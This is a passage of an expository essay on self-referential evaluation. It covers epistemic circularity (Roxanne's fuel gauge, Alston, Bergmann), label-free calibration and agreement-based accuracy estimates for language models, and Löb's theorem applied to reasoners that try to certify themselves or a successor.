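# Self-referential evaluation: how an AI system can assess its own model of the world and of itself

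## What is circular about a model assessing itself, and when does it matter?

In self-referential evaluation, a system supplies some of the evidence or judgement about its own accuracy. A language model (a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions) does this when it states how sure it is of an answer or marks its own work. This is useful because the model is already available, while independent answers are hard to get and, for some questions, nobody has them. But a model that has something wrong may rely on the same wrong belief when it checks its answer. Philosophers have argued about this kind of circularity since antiquity, mostly using eyesight, memory and witnesses as examples, and they still disagree about whether the circularity itself is a fault.

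The world-model of a robot that lifts boxes in a warehouse is whatever in the robot lets it predict its environment, such as the expectation that a tall box will tip if pushed near the top. A world-model may be an explicit simulator, or it may be knowledge spread through a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), with no single part that an engineer could identify. The robot's self-model is its knowledge of its own abilities, behaviour and internal states, such as the fact that it can lift twenty kilograms but not thirty. A label is a correct answer obtained independently of the model under assessment. If the robot guesses that a box weighs eighteen kilograms, the reading on a good scale is a label, but a second guess by the robot is not.

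A robot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that it completes 80% of the lifts it rates at 80%. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. A system can have either without the other. A robot that puts 99% on every lift it completes and 95% on every lift it drops discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated. If a robot completes 70% of its lifts and rates each one at 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which box to leave to somebody else. Measuring either property directly requires labels.

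A model can take part in its own assessment in three ways. First, it answers the questions. This alone is not circular, since a model that does sums while a calculator marks them is in the same position as any examinee. Second, it may also judge its own answers, which is self-evaluation in the strict sense. The same error can then affect both the answer and the judgement. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will write that date and then mark it correct. Asking a fresh copy of the model changes little, because the copy has the same weights. Third, the model may write the questions or operate the scoring software. Labels from outside do not fully solve the problem, because a model with a blind spot may never write a question about it, and letting a model run its own tests raises further problems.

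### The driver and the fuel gauge

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard philosophical example of a self-assessment gone wrong. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes a version that runs for ten days. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works, but she has no reason to believe that it works. She cannot see into the tank and does not remember filling it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she infers that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and counts a second success. After ten days she has ten successes and no failures, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

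If those ten successes were genuine, they would be very strong evidence. A gauge that pointed at random to one of five readings would have a one-in-five chance of being right on a given day, and about a one-in-ten-million chance of being right ten days in a row. Yet hardly anyone thinks Roxanne's conclusion is justified. She compared the gauge only with beliefs she had taken from it, never with the tank.

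An argument of this sort is epistemically circular, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines as defending the reliability of a source of belief with premises that themselves come from that source. The term is William Alston's, and Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, distinguishes it from the cruder fault of logical circularity, where the conclusion appears among the premises. In his example, someone collects a large sample of beliefs formed by looking, finds that 97% of them were true, and infers that sense perception is reliable. The premises don't include that conclusion, since they are only about things like goldfinches outside kitchen windows. But checking that there really was a goldfinch means looking again, looking at a photograph, or reading an instrument, all of which rely on sight.

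So the flaw can't be seen in the text of the argument. Every step may be valid and every premise true, but the problem is where the premises came from. Similarly, a reported accuracy of 97% looks the same whether a model's answers were marked against an answer key or by the model itself.

Roxanne's procedure is what philosophers call bootstrapping: she builds a good record for a source by checking its outputs against themselves. Barnett contrasts it with a more direct procedure. Raymond is visiting an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He wants to know whether the man in front of him is a knight, so he asks him. The man replies that he is, and Raymond believes him. Barnett calls this self-verification. (AI researchers usually mean something narrower by the word: a model judging whether a particular answer that it produced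 is correct.)

Raymond's method is better than Roxanne's in one respect, though it looks even sillier, because it can count against the source. Bootstrapping is "guaranteed in advance", in Barnett's phrase, to favour the source, since Roxanne will count the reading as a success whatever the gauge reads. The man on the island could have answered no, as a fool does half the time.

### Is the circle itself the fault?

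Barnett argues that it is illegitimate to trust a questionable source on any subject, and no more so when the subject is the source's own reliability. On this view, Roxanne's mistake is believing on the first morning that the tank is full, and the arithmetic of the next nine days only makes that mistake easier to see.

To make this precise, Barnett moves from outright belief to degrees of confidence. Suppose a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be a guesser who is right half the time. Before it answers a yes-or-no question, the chance that its answer will be right is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, or 75%. Barnett calls this the source's expected reliability. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, and the source doesn't favor either, we should also be 75% confident in the answer it gives.

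Somebody who stays 75% confident in each answer cannot bootstrap, because bootstrapping depends on trusting a source more than it has earned. Over a long run of questions, the source will almost certainly have been either perfect, with every answer right, or guessing, with about half right. Confidence of 75% in each answer corresponds to even odds between those outcomes, which is where the inquiry began. Raising that confidence to 90% would mean believing that the source is 80% likely to be perfect, and no evidence for that has come in.

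The defence needs qualifying for testimony about oneself. Carol is on an island with only knights and fools, in equal numbers as far as she knows. She asks a man, A, about another man, B. If A says that B is a knight, her confidence that B is one should rise from 50% to 75%. If A says that he himself is a knight, her confidence that he is one should rise only to two thirds. A knight is certain to call himself a knight and a fool does so half the time, which gives (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3. A is no less accurate about himself than about B, but his self-report is weaker evidence because every mistake a fool makes about himself is a false claim to be a knight. When he is wrong about other people, he sometimes calls a knight a fool.

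The man's answer has raised the probability that he is a knight from a half to two thirds, so Carol has learned something about a source's reliability by asking that source. Her only outside information was a fair idea of what kinds of people live on the island, and the result depends heavily on it. If the island also has knaves, the man might be a knight, who is always right, a fool, who is right half the time, or a knave, who is never right. Suppose all three are equally likely. A knave asked whether he is a knight will falsely say yes. After a yes, the chances are 40% for a knight, 40% for a knave and 20% for a fool, so the man's expected reliability is still one half. The answer has made the extreme possibilities more likely but has given Carol no more reason to rely on him.

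This seems the right frame for AI systems, because it replaces a vague worry about circularity with a question about which kinds of model are possible. A favourable self-report carries some weight if the realistic alternatives to an accurate model are models that guess, but much less if they include models whose training made them sound confident regardless of accuracy. The starting odds for each kind of model have to come from outside Barnett's account.

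He also suggests that people may be entitled to rely on their own memory and reasoning without first verifying them, though not on gauges or strangers. A model rereading its own answer could be more like a person remembering or more like Roxanne reading her gauge. The difference hardly affects the people who deploy the model, because they rely on it as Roxanne relies on the gauge, so the exemption would not cover them.

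### Cheap knowledge or none

Nobody can check everything before using anything, and this leads to a dilemma. The philosopher Stewart Cohen framed it using the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. If the principle is false, Roxanne can know that the tank is full just by reading a gauge that happens to work. From ten such pieces of knowledge, she can then come to know by induction that the gauge works, without ever having tested it. This is the problem of easy knowledge.

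Suppose instead that the principle is true in its strong form, so that Roxanne must know a source is reliable before she can gain knowledge from it, and must know this without relying on that source. Then she has to check the gauge with something else, such as a dipstick, which she may not use until she has checked that too. Because she has a finite number of sources, she eventually returns to one she has already used, or she stops and knows nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as the ancient problem of the criterion and concludes that no solution yet offered is fully satisfactory. It also rejects the reply that knowledge of the tank and knowledge of the gauge arrive together once the whole set of beliefs is coherent enough, because Roxanne could follow the same steps as before and still acquire both too easily.

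Alston argues that a belief based on sight can be justified simply because it arose from experience in the normal way and nothing overrides it. The believer need not first have justified a theory about the reliability of sight. The premises of the track-record argument can therefore be justified, and so can its conclusion. But the circularity prevents the argument from persuading anyone who really doubts that sight is reliable, since they will reject the premises along with the conclusion. It also prevents what he calls "full reflective assurance". Anyone who insists on showing that every premise is justified, and then does the same for the premises used to show that, soon has to use the reliability of sight as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular.

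If a source is reliable, its own record can show that it is. Alston saw that this is not much help to someone choosing between sources, because the same is true of crystal-ball gazing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later passage in which he complains that this kind of support offers "a stone instead of bread". A laboratory deciding whether to release a model needs evidence of the model's reliability that doesn't assume the model is reliable.

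Michael Bergmann distinguishes malignant from benign circularity by whether the person has, or ought to have, a doubt about the source. A reason to think that your colour vision is faulty undermines every belief about colour that rests on it, and an argument built from those same beliefs cannot restore them. Without such a doubt, the circularity may do no harm. The usual objection is that Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge, she just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and her procedure still looks worthless. That is a serious objection to a philosophical account of justification. It matters less for evaluating AI, because people test a model precisely when they suspect that it may be wrong, which makes any circularity in the test malignant by Bergmann's criterion.

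Bondy takes a stricter view in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* and holds that circular arguments never justify their conclusions, even when the source is reliable. Unreliable sources are plentiful and can generate the same arguments in their own support, so believing whatever a circular track record supports is an unreliable habit. Hilary Kornblith had pointed out that a person might have an unconscious knack for using such arguments only for good sources. Bondy replies that this knack would not make the method good, just as Wayne Gretzky playing well with a bad hockey stick would not make it a good stick.

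Bondy acknowledges that his argument depends on the ratio of reliable to unreliable sources among those that can vouch for themselves. He thinks perception survives the parallel objection from hallucinations because accurate perceptions far outnumber them, but he sees no such majority of reliable sources here. One can dispute his estimate, and could in principle measure the ratio for a particular class of models. Either way, the quantity that matters is how often an unreliable source would have produced the same favourable result.

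Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, thinks that circularity is unavoidable, since nobody can argue for the reliability of memory without using memory. It had therefore better not always be vicious. He calls it foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable solely because the witness says so. But if a witness gives rich testimony, a critical listener can use that testimony to judge the witness. This is probably because a long story offers many chances to find contradictions, while a bare claim to be reliable offers none.

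*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* (Fleisher, 2019) adds a condition to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. The person's other ways of forming beliefs must also have tested that process appropriately. Roxanne fails this condition, and a driver who has checked the gauge with a dipstick meets it. A sceptic can still ask what tested the other methods, but the condition rules out Roxanne's procedure without ruling out science. In practice, the greater danger is that two methods share a fault. A second dial wired to the same float in the tank will repeat any error the float causes, so a driver who counts it as a separate method gains very little.

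### Could the check have failed?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, measures how much a check should change our confidence in a source. The odds that the source is reliable after the check equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the result if the source is reliable and divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. When those two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, so the check provides no evidence about reliability. The practical test of a self-assessment is therefore to ask how likely it was to come out well if the model was bad.

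Roxanne's comparison fails because she checks the gauge against a belief copied from the gauge. The two are certain to match whether or not the gauge works, so no number of matches changes the odds that it does.

She can do slightly better by taking a reading with the car parked and the tank unchanged, switching the ignition off and on, and taking another. Suppose that a reliable gauge gives the same reading twice 95% of the time, and that a gauge pointing at random to one of five positions does so 20% of the time. If she starts with even odds that the gauge is reliable, matching readings raise the odds to 95 to 20, or a probability of about 83%, and different readings lower the probability to about 6%. She still has no label, and all her data came from the gauge, but she learns a good deal when the readings match because they could have differed.

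Unfortunately she has assumed that a bad gauge is a random one. A needle that has stuck in place gives the same reading every time. Let her start with one third on each possibility and repeat the check, treating each repetition as a fresh trial:

| State of the gauge | Chance of agreement | Probability at the start | After one agreement | After ten agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 95% | 33% | 44% | 37% |
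| Random | 20% | 33% | 9% | close to 0% |
| Stuck | 100% | 33% | 47% | 63% |

The first agreement between readings raises the probability that the gauge is reliable, mostly by lowering the probability that it is random. The probability that it is reliable peaks at about 46% after the second agreement, so it never reaches one half. It then declines with further agreement, because a jammed needle is slightly more likely than a working one to repeat a reading perfectly.

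Philosophers also distinguish random from systematic unreliability. Some hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this condition to eyesight, using a suggestion from Alvin Goldman. If vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs and people would notice, so perhaps they can know that it is not randomly unreliable, but if it were systematically unreliable, their beliefs would be consistent and they would trust it just as they do now.

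Self-checks can expose a model's inconsistencies, but on their own they cannot expose an error that the model makes consistently. A model that is guessing at a treaty's date may give different years when someone asks repeatedly, and the variation suggests that it is guessing. But a model that learned one wrong year from its training text can give that year every time and judge it correct whenever it checks.

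Catching the stuck needle takes a little knowledge that did not come from the gauge. Bondy notes that ordinary drivers know without thinking that the needle should fall as the car covers distance and rise after refueling. Checking for this catches a stuck gauge but can miss one that reads an eighth of a tank too high, since its needle still falls and rises when it should. To find that error, Roxanne needs a label, which here is a direct measurement of the fuel, obtained for instance by draining the tank into a measuring can.

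## What can a model learn about its own accuracy without outside answers?

Any forecaster that gives probabilities can calculate, without labels, how accurate it should expect to be. It needs a way to score forecasts, such as the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower loss is better. An 80% forecast of rain has a loss of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

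Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and reports r, which may be a different number. It expects to lose (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, which comes to:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r = p. A forecaster that puts the chance of rain at 80% therefore expects to lose 0.16 with its own forecast and 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 with a rival's 60%. The rival expects to lose 0.24 with its own forecast and 0.28 with the first forecaster's. Each concludes that it is the better forecaster. If it rains on one such day in ten, the first will lose an average of 0.58 a day and the rival 0.34, and neither could have learned this from its own calculation.

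Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters always minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe. Under some other rules, a forecaster would recommend an exaggerating rival over itself. For example, if the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, rather than the squared distance, a forecaster that believes an event is 80% likely expects to lose 0.32 by saying 80% but only 0.20 by saying 100%.

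The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1971 that nobody could fully trust a method of inductive reasoning unless it was "immodest", meaning that it rated itself at least as accurate as any competitor. Anyone who trusted a method that failed this test would have reason to switch to a competitor. But passing the test doesn't show that a method is accurate, because under a proper scoring rule bad forecasters pass too.

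Self-recommendation applies only to a rival's forecast that is already known and that the forecaster doesn't treat as evidence. The 80% forecaster would defer to somebody who looks out of the window before answering, because it expects that person's forecast to incur no loss. So a forecaster can tell that more information would help, but it can't tell from its expected score that it is poorly using the information it already has.

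The expected score is also a prediction that someone with labels could test. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) identifies two main reasons for wanting calibration, one of which is that it lets people who rely on forecasts estimate their losses correctly. A forecaster that is 90% confident in its answer to every question predicts an average Brier loss of 0.09. If only half of its answers are right, the actual loss is 0.41. The two losses match only if it is right 90% of the time.

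### Certain of its own calibration

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian can't doubt that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. A coherent Bayesian is someone whose probabilities obey the usual axioms and who revises them by conditioning on each new observation. Suppose this person forecasts the probability of snow every morning and sees every evening whether it snowed. Whatever has happened so far, they expect the difference between today's outcome and today's forecast to be zero on average, since otherwise they would have given a different forecast. Such differences average out over a long enough run, even if one looks only at Tuesdays or only at days with a forecast above 90%. The forecaster must therefore assign probability 1 to being calibrated eventually.

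Suppose a forecaster's prior (its probabilities before any data) treats each day's snow as the toss of a fair coin. It snows on 900 of the first 1,000 days. The forecaster still gives a 50% chance of snow tomorrow and remains certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run, because under its prior the first 1,000 days were a fluke whose effect on the average will shrink as more days pass. A forecaster with a broader prior would have learned from the snow, but it would have been just as certain of its eventual calibration. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) makes the general point that a coherent Bayesian can learn something about the sequence from a record of poor calibration, but will never change its method of inference because of it.

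In 1985 David Oakes gave an example in which every deterministic forecaster fails. In the form stated by V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, an adversary reads each day's forecast, makes it snow if the forecast probability of snow is below one half, and keeps it dry otherwise. It then snows on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one. A more sophisticated deterministic method would fail too, because the adversary only has to know what probability the forecaster will give.

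Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a reply in 1998. Their forecaster draws its forecast at random, and the adversary has to choose the weather knowing the odds of each draw but not the result. This forecaster is almost sure to be calibrated in the long run on any sequence. Sham Kakade and Foster later showed that very little randomness is enough, since the forecaster can calculate a forecast in the ordinary way and then randomly round it up or down by a small amount. V'yugin proved that the adversary can still force some calibration error if the possible forecasts stay a fixed distance apart. With forecasts in whole percentage points, though, the error he shows it can force is only a quarter of a point.

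All these forecasters find out every day whether it snowed. Foster and Vohra's method requires no understanding of the weather, but it does require a record of these outcomes, which a model without labels doesn't have.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, studies how common it is for a sequence to defeat a forecaster. He uses "typical" in a topological sense, which doesn't mean "probable". The result can be explained with a game in which two players take turns extending a record of snowy and dry days, each adding as many days as they like. One player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the infinite record, and the other, the spoiler, wants to prevent this. The spoiler can always win by copying Oakes's adversary on each turn until the average error on either high or low forecasts exceeds 0.25. Her opponent can bring the error back down, but she can raise it again on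 her next turn, so it never settles at zero. Because the spoiler can always keep the record out of the set of sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated, topologists call that set "meagre" and treat it as negligible.

A meagre set can still have probability 1. For example, the sequences of coin tosses in which heads come up half the time in the long run are also meagre, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Belot's theorem therefore doesn't show that forecasters usually fail, and he accepts that it creates no special problem for practical statisticians. He objects to the idea that rationality requires a Bayesian forecaster to be certain of success at a task where, by one respectable measure, success is rare. The certainty that Dawid described follows from coherence alone, so a forecaster whose prior fitted the world badly would be just as certain.

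### Two worlds, one set of outputs

Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that a language model can't measure its calibration without labels (known correct answers), even by answering several times or asking a second model for its opinion. Suppose a model says it is 90% confident on every question. Consider two cases, one where it is right 90% of the time and one where it is right 50% of the time, with identical answers, explanations and second thoughts in both. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate of the gap between confidence and accuracy in both cases, although the true gap is 0 in the first and 0.4 in the second. An estimate of 0.2 is off by 0.2 in each case, and any other estimate is off by more in at least one.

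Looking inside the model doesn't help by itself, because its weights are the same in both worlds too. In Wang's words, calibration is "a property of the model-world interface, not of the model alone".

In its main case, the theorem puts the worst-case error of any label-free estimate at one half or more, but the printed proof contains a mistake. It compares a calibrated world with one in which accuracy exceeds confidence by 1, which is impossible because a model that is 90% confident would have to be right 190% of the time. The proof is easy to repair by using a world where every answer is wrong instead. There, the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the model's average confidence, so the worst-case error must be at least half of that, or 0.45 for the model that is 90% confident. Wang tested three language models on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and their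 average confidence ranged from 0.96 to 0.99, so the repaired bound for them is only slightly below one half.

A bigger limitation is that the bound covers every possible world, including many absurd ones, such as a world where a model is wrong to answer that Paris is the capital of France and that seven eights are fifty-six. Someone willing to assume that the gap is at most 0.1, perhaps because similar models have never done worse, could guess 0.05 and be off by at most 0.05. That assumption would supply information that otherwise comes from labels, and somebody probably needed labels to establish it.

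The same goes for Wang's claim that a second model acting as a judge can't help, however capable it is. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate calibration with fallible judges whose error rates are known. A judge that approves 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones will approve a share 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.7a of the answers from a model with accuracy a. If it approves 66% of the answers that the model gave at 90% confidence, the model's accuracy on them is (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 80%, so the model is overconfident by ten percentage points. This calculation doesn't require anyone to look up those answers, but someone has to find the judge's error rates first, and the result will be wrong if the judge is more likely to approve a wrong answer when the model sounds sure.

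Wang claims in the abstract that self-evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information about calibration". This is defensible only for calibration error, and only without further assumptions. All three models tested on MMLU were still right more often when they were more confident, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. But confidence didn't reliably predict the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, as that correlation was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Somebody could use the confidence of a model like this to choose which answers to check first, but not to work out how many are wrong.

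The two-worlds argument is sound without the experiments, which add little support to the theorem. Wang calculates the correlations across groups of answers with similar confidence, and some results rest on very few groups. A reported correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67 implies just three groups, and with three, only a perfect ordering could have been significant. One model scored 0 out of 701 on the WinoGrande benchmark, although each question has only two options. This looks more like a fault in the scoring than a fact about the model.

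### What contradictions prove

The argument requires that some set of true answers would make the model calibrated, and sometimes the model's own answers rule this out. Suppose that, for every email it sorts, a model gives an 80% probability of "yes" to both "Is this a complaint?" and "Is this something other than a complaint?" The true frequencies must add up to 100%, but the stated probabilities add up to 160%. This 60-point excess is spread over two questions, so the average error is at least 30 points.

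In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) derives the largest lower bound on calibration error that a model's answers and the logical relations between the questions can support. A question with no logical tie to any other never gives a positive bound, because events could always happen at exactly the rates the model stated. Even a positive bound doesn't identify the faulty answer, since one of two conflicting answers could be exactly right and the other badly wrong. A model whose answers never contradict each other passes every check of this kind, even if they are wrong.

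A model can contradict itself on every email and still be calibrated on each question. Suppose half the emails are complaints. Asked whether an email is a complaint, the model answers 0% or 100% and is always right. Asked whether it is not a complaint, the model always answers 50%. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the two answers for each email add up to either 50% or 150%. Calibration on each question only requires the average answers to add up to 100%, so an auditor who measured the contradiction email by email and reported it as calibration error would be wrong about this model.

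Models give contradictory answers in practice. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, in which the probabilities of three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average when the auditors asked about them one at a time. Kato then tested four predictors on two data sets with an analysis fixed in advance. One of the eight combinations didn't pass the pilot stage. In each of the other seven, the method established some miscalibration without using any labels, with lower bounds on it between 0.029 and 0.194. This is a counterexample to "exactly zero information", although the method can only show that a model is miscalibrated, not that it is well calibrated.

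Contradictions between two models work in the same way. If one model's average estimate of the chance of default over a set of loans is 70% and another's is 50%, at least one of them must be off by ten percentage points or more. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such conflicts to correct a strong but poorly calibrated model with a weaker, better calibrated one. It proves that improvement can be guaranteed exactly when no possible pattern of outcomes would make both models calibrated. The user still has to know which model is better calibrated.

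A simpler bound applies to answers given without probabilities. Suppose each question has exactly one correct answer, and two sets of answers differ on a fraction d of the questions. At least one of the two answers is wrong wherever they differ, so the two error rates add up to at least d and average at least d/2. If two models differ on 300 of 1,000 questions, they have made at least 300 mistakes between them, so their average error rate is at least 15%, and so is the worse model's. The same bound applies when one model answers all the questions twice. With more attempts, the number of wrong answers to a question is at least the number that differ from the most common answer. For example, if five attempts split three to two, at least two are wrong.

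The rate of disagreement shows that the two models' average accuracy is at most 85%, but it sets no upper limit on their errors. They may have made the same mistake on all 700 questions where they agree, and may both be wrong, in different ways, on the other 300, so their average accuracy could be zero.

### From agreement to accuracy

Getting from a limit to an estimate requires an assumption about how models go wrong. The classic assumption is that their mistakes are independent, so one model getting a question wrong doesn't change the probability that another did too. Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Define a model's edge as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a model that guesses at random has an edge of 0 and a perfect model has an edge of 1. Two models agree when both are right or both are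 wrong, so twice their rate of agreement, minus one, equals the product of their edges.

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same steps, which use no labels, give 80% for B and 70% for C.

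Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so we must also assume that the models do better than chance. That is usually reasonable, but it is often unreasonable to assume that they make errors independently. If B is a copy of A, the two always agree, and if each agrees with C on 66% of the questions, the formula gives A and B an accuracy of 100%, whatever mistakes they share.

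Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, apply a more elaborate version of this idea to nine small language models and 1,560 questions. Their method alternates between inferring the unknown answers from the current estimates of each model's reliability and re-estimating the reliabilities from the inferred answers. Weighting the models' answers by these reliabilities worked about as well as using weights fitted to labels. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, had earlier combined agreement with logical constraints to estimate accuracy to within a few percent of its true value on four data sets. A broken constraint proves that at least one answer is wrong, so it is stronger evidence than agreement, which only suggests that the answers are right.

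Agreement among models can be an excellent guide to accuracy when most of them are correct. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four models could tell which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. Across eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the majority was very close to accuracy (97.2% against 97.0% in one case, and 44.2% against 43.0% in another). But the models shared a tendency to answer "right". This made them agree and score well on a chart where every symbol pointed right, without necessarily reading it, and could make them agree on the wrong answer if every symbol pointed left.

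Another approach trains the same network several times from different random starting points and uses the rate at which the runs disagree to estimate their error rate. Yiding Jiang and colleagues proved in 2022 that the two rates are equal on average if the runs are calibrated as a group, so that, for example, when 80% of them answer yes, yes is correct 80% of the time. In that case a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly chosen runs disagree with the same probability. If yes is correct only half the time, the error rate rises to 50% but the disagreement rate stays at 32%. The method therefore has to assume calibration to estimate accuracy, so it is little help in checking calibration. *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling* (2023), which adapted the idea to language tasks, first used labelled data to fit the relation between agreement and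 accuracy.

Checking a model's answer with a different model seems more promising than asking the same model again, because a different model can catch mistakes that only the first one makes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), a second model reads the first model's answer without writing its own, and disagreement between the two serves as a warning. This detected wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did on MMLU, trivia questions and school mathematics. The method can't be expected to catch a mistake that both models make with confidence. Repeating a question to one model can also miss mistakes, even when the question is varied. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two families of frontier models on four sets of financial questions, varied the questions in several ways, and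 found cases where a model gave the identical wrong answer to every version.

Some label-free estimates rest on a very well-founded assumption. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) considers scientists who run thousands of statistical tests at once and don't know which effects are real. When there is no effect, a valid p-value is, by construction, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So if 4,000 of 10,000 tests give p-values above 0.5, and real effects seldom do, about 8,000 of the tests had no effect to find. Around 80 of those should fall below 0.01 by chance. If 400 tests fall below 0.01, about a fifth of them are false alarms, and a scientist who gave each of the 400 effects an 80% chance of being real was well calibrated. Nobody has a comparable law for how confident a language model will be when it is wrong.

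## Can a reasoner prove itself trustworthy or contain a full model of itself?

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. A formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), consists of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them, and a computer can check whether a proof follows the rules. Löb's limit applies even though mathematics seems the most promising place for a reasoner to vouch for itself, since a proof doesn't depend on outside data.

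### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "the system has a proof of φ". Arithmetic can express this, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode any such string. Trusting the system about φ means accepting □φ → φ: if the system has a proof of φ, then φ is true. Löb's theorem is that the system can prove this for a given φ only if it can prove φ itself:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

Suppose φ is a conjecture that the axioms can't settle. Then the axioms also can't prove the seemingly harmless statement that if they prove φ, φ is true. If they could prove that statement, they would prove φ as well.

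*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the proof line by line. The proof uses a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", written ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Kurt Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences produces such a ψ for every φ. Now suppose the system proves □φ → φ.

1. If the system proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. It then proves □ψ too, since it can check its own proof of ψ.
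3. From these two results it proves φ. The system can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption □φ → φ, it proves □ψ → φ.
5. That is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
6. It therefore proves □ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is just another way of denying that it is provable, which amounts to asserting that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, and so is inconsistent. (Gödel found this in 1931 by a different route.)

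A system's proof of its own consistency is poor evidence that it is consistent, because in standard logic an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including a statement of its own consistency. Gödel's theorem implies that, among systems strong enough for arithmetic, only inconsistent ones can prove their own consistency. A stronger system can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but then someone has to decide whether to trust the stronger system.

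### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 how this affects an agent that can build or rewrite agents. Imagine a chemical plant controller that takes an action only after proving it safe. It is considering a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument: the successor will act only after proving an action safe, and whatever it proves is true, so whatever it does will be safe.

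The second step of that argument is □φ → φ, where φ stands for "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, the controller can prove this step only for actions it can already prove safe. If it could prove the step for every action, including draining the coolant, it could also prove that draining the coolant is safe. So it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it acts on that reasoning itself. It faces the same problem when deciding whether to keep itself running until tomorrow, because tomorrow's controller is also a successor.

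A reasoner can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A reasoner using T₁₀₀ can approve one using T₉₉, which can approve one using T₉₈. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and a reasoner using T₀ can't approve even a successor that also uses T₀.

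This is a problem for agents that accept nothing without proof. Engineers don't normally require proof before trusting next year's software, and a language model asserts many things it couldn't derive from any axioms. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't limit how well a trained network can judge its own reliability, but it does rule out a system that certifies its own reasoning once and for all.

### Giving up one of the assumptions

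Löb's argument also works for some formal theories of belief, and Ahrenbach identifies four conditions under which it does. The language must contain self-referring sentences. The agent must believe B whenever it believes both A and "if A then B". It must believe every theorem of the logic. And whenever it believes something, it must believe that it believes it, which is called positive introspection. The standard logic of belief meets the last three conditions and has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Adding self-reference makes this logic inconsistent. Since the axiom implies that the agent never believes 0 = 1, "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem. The agent therefore believes it, and by Löb's theorem also believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom.

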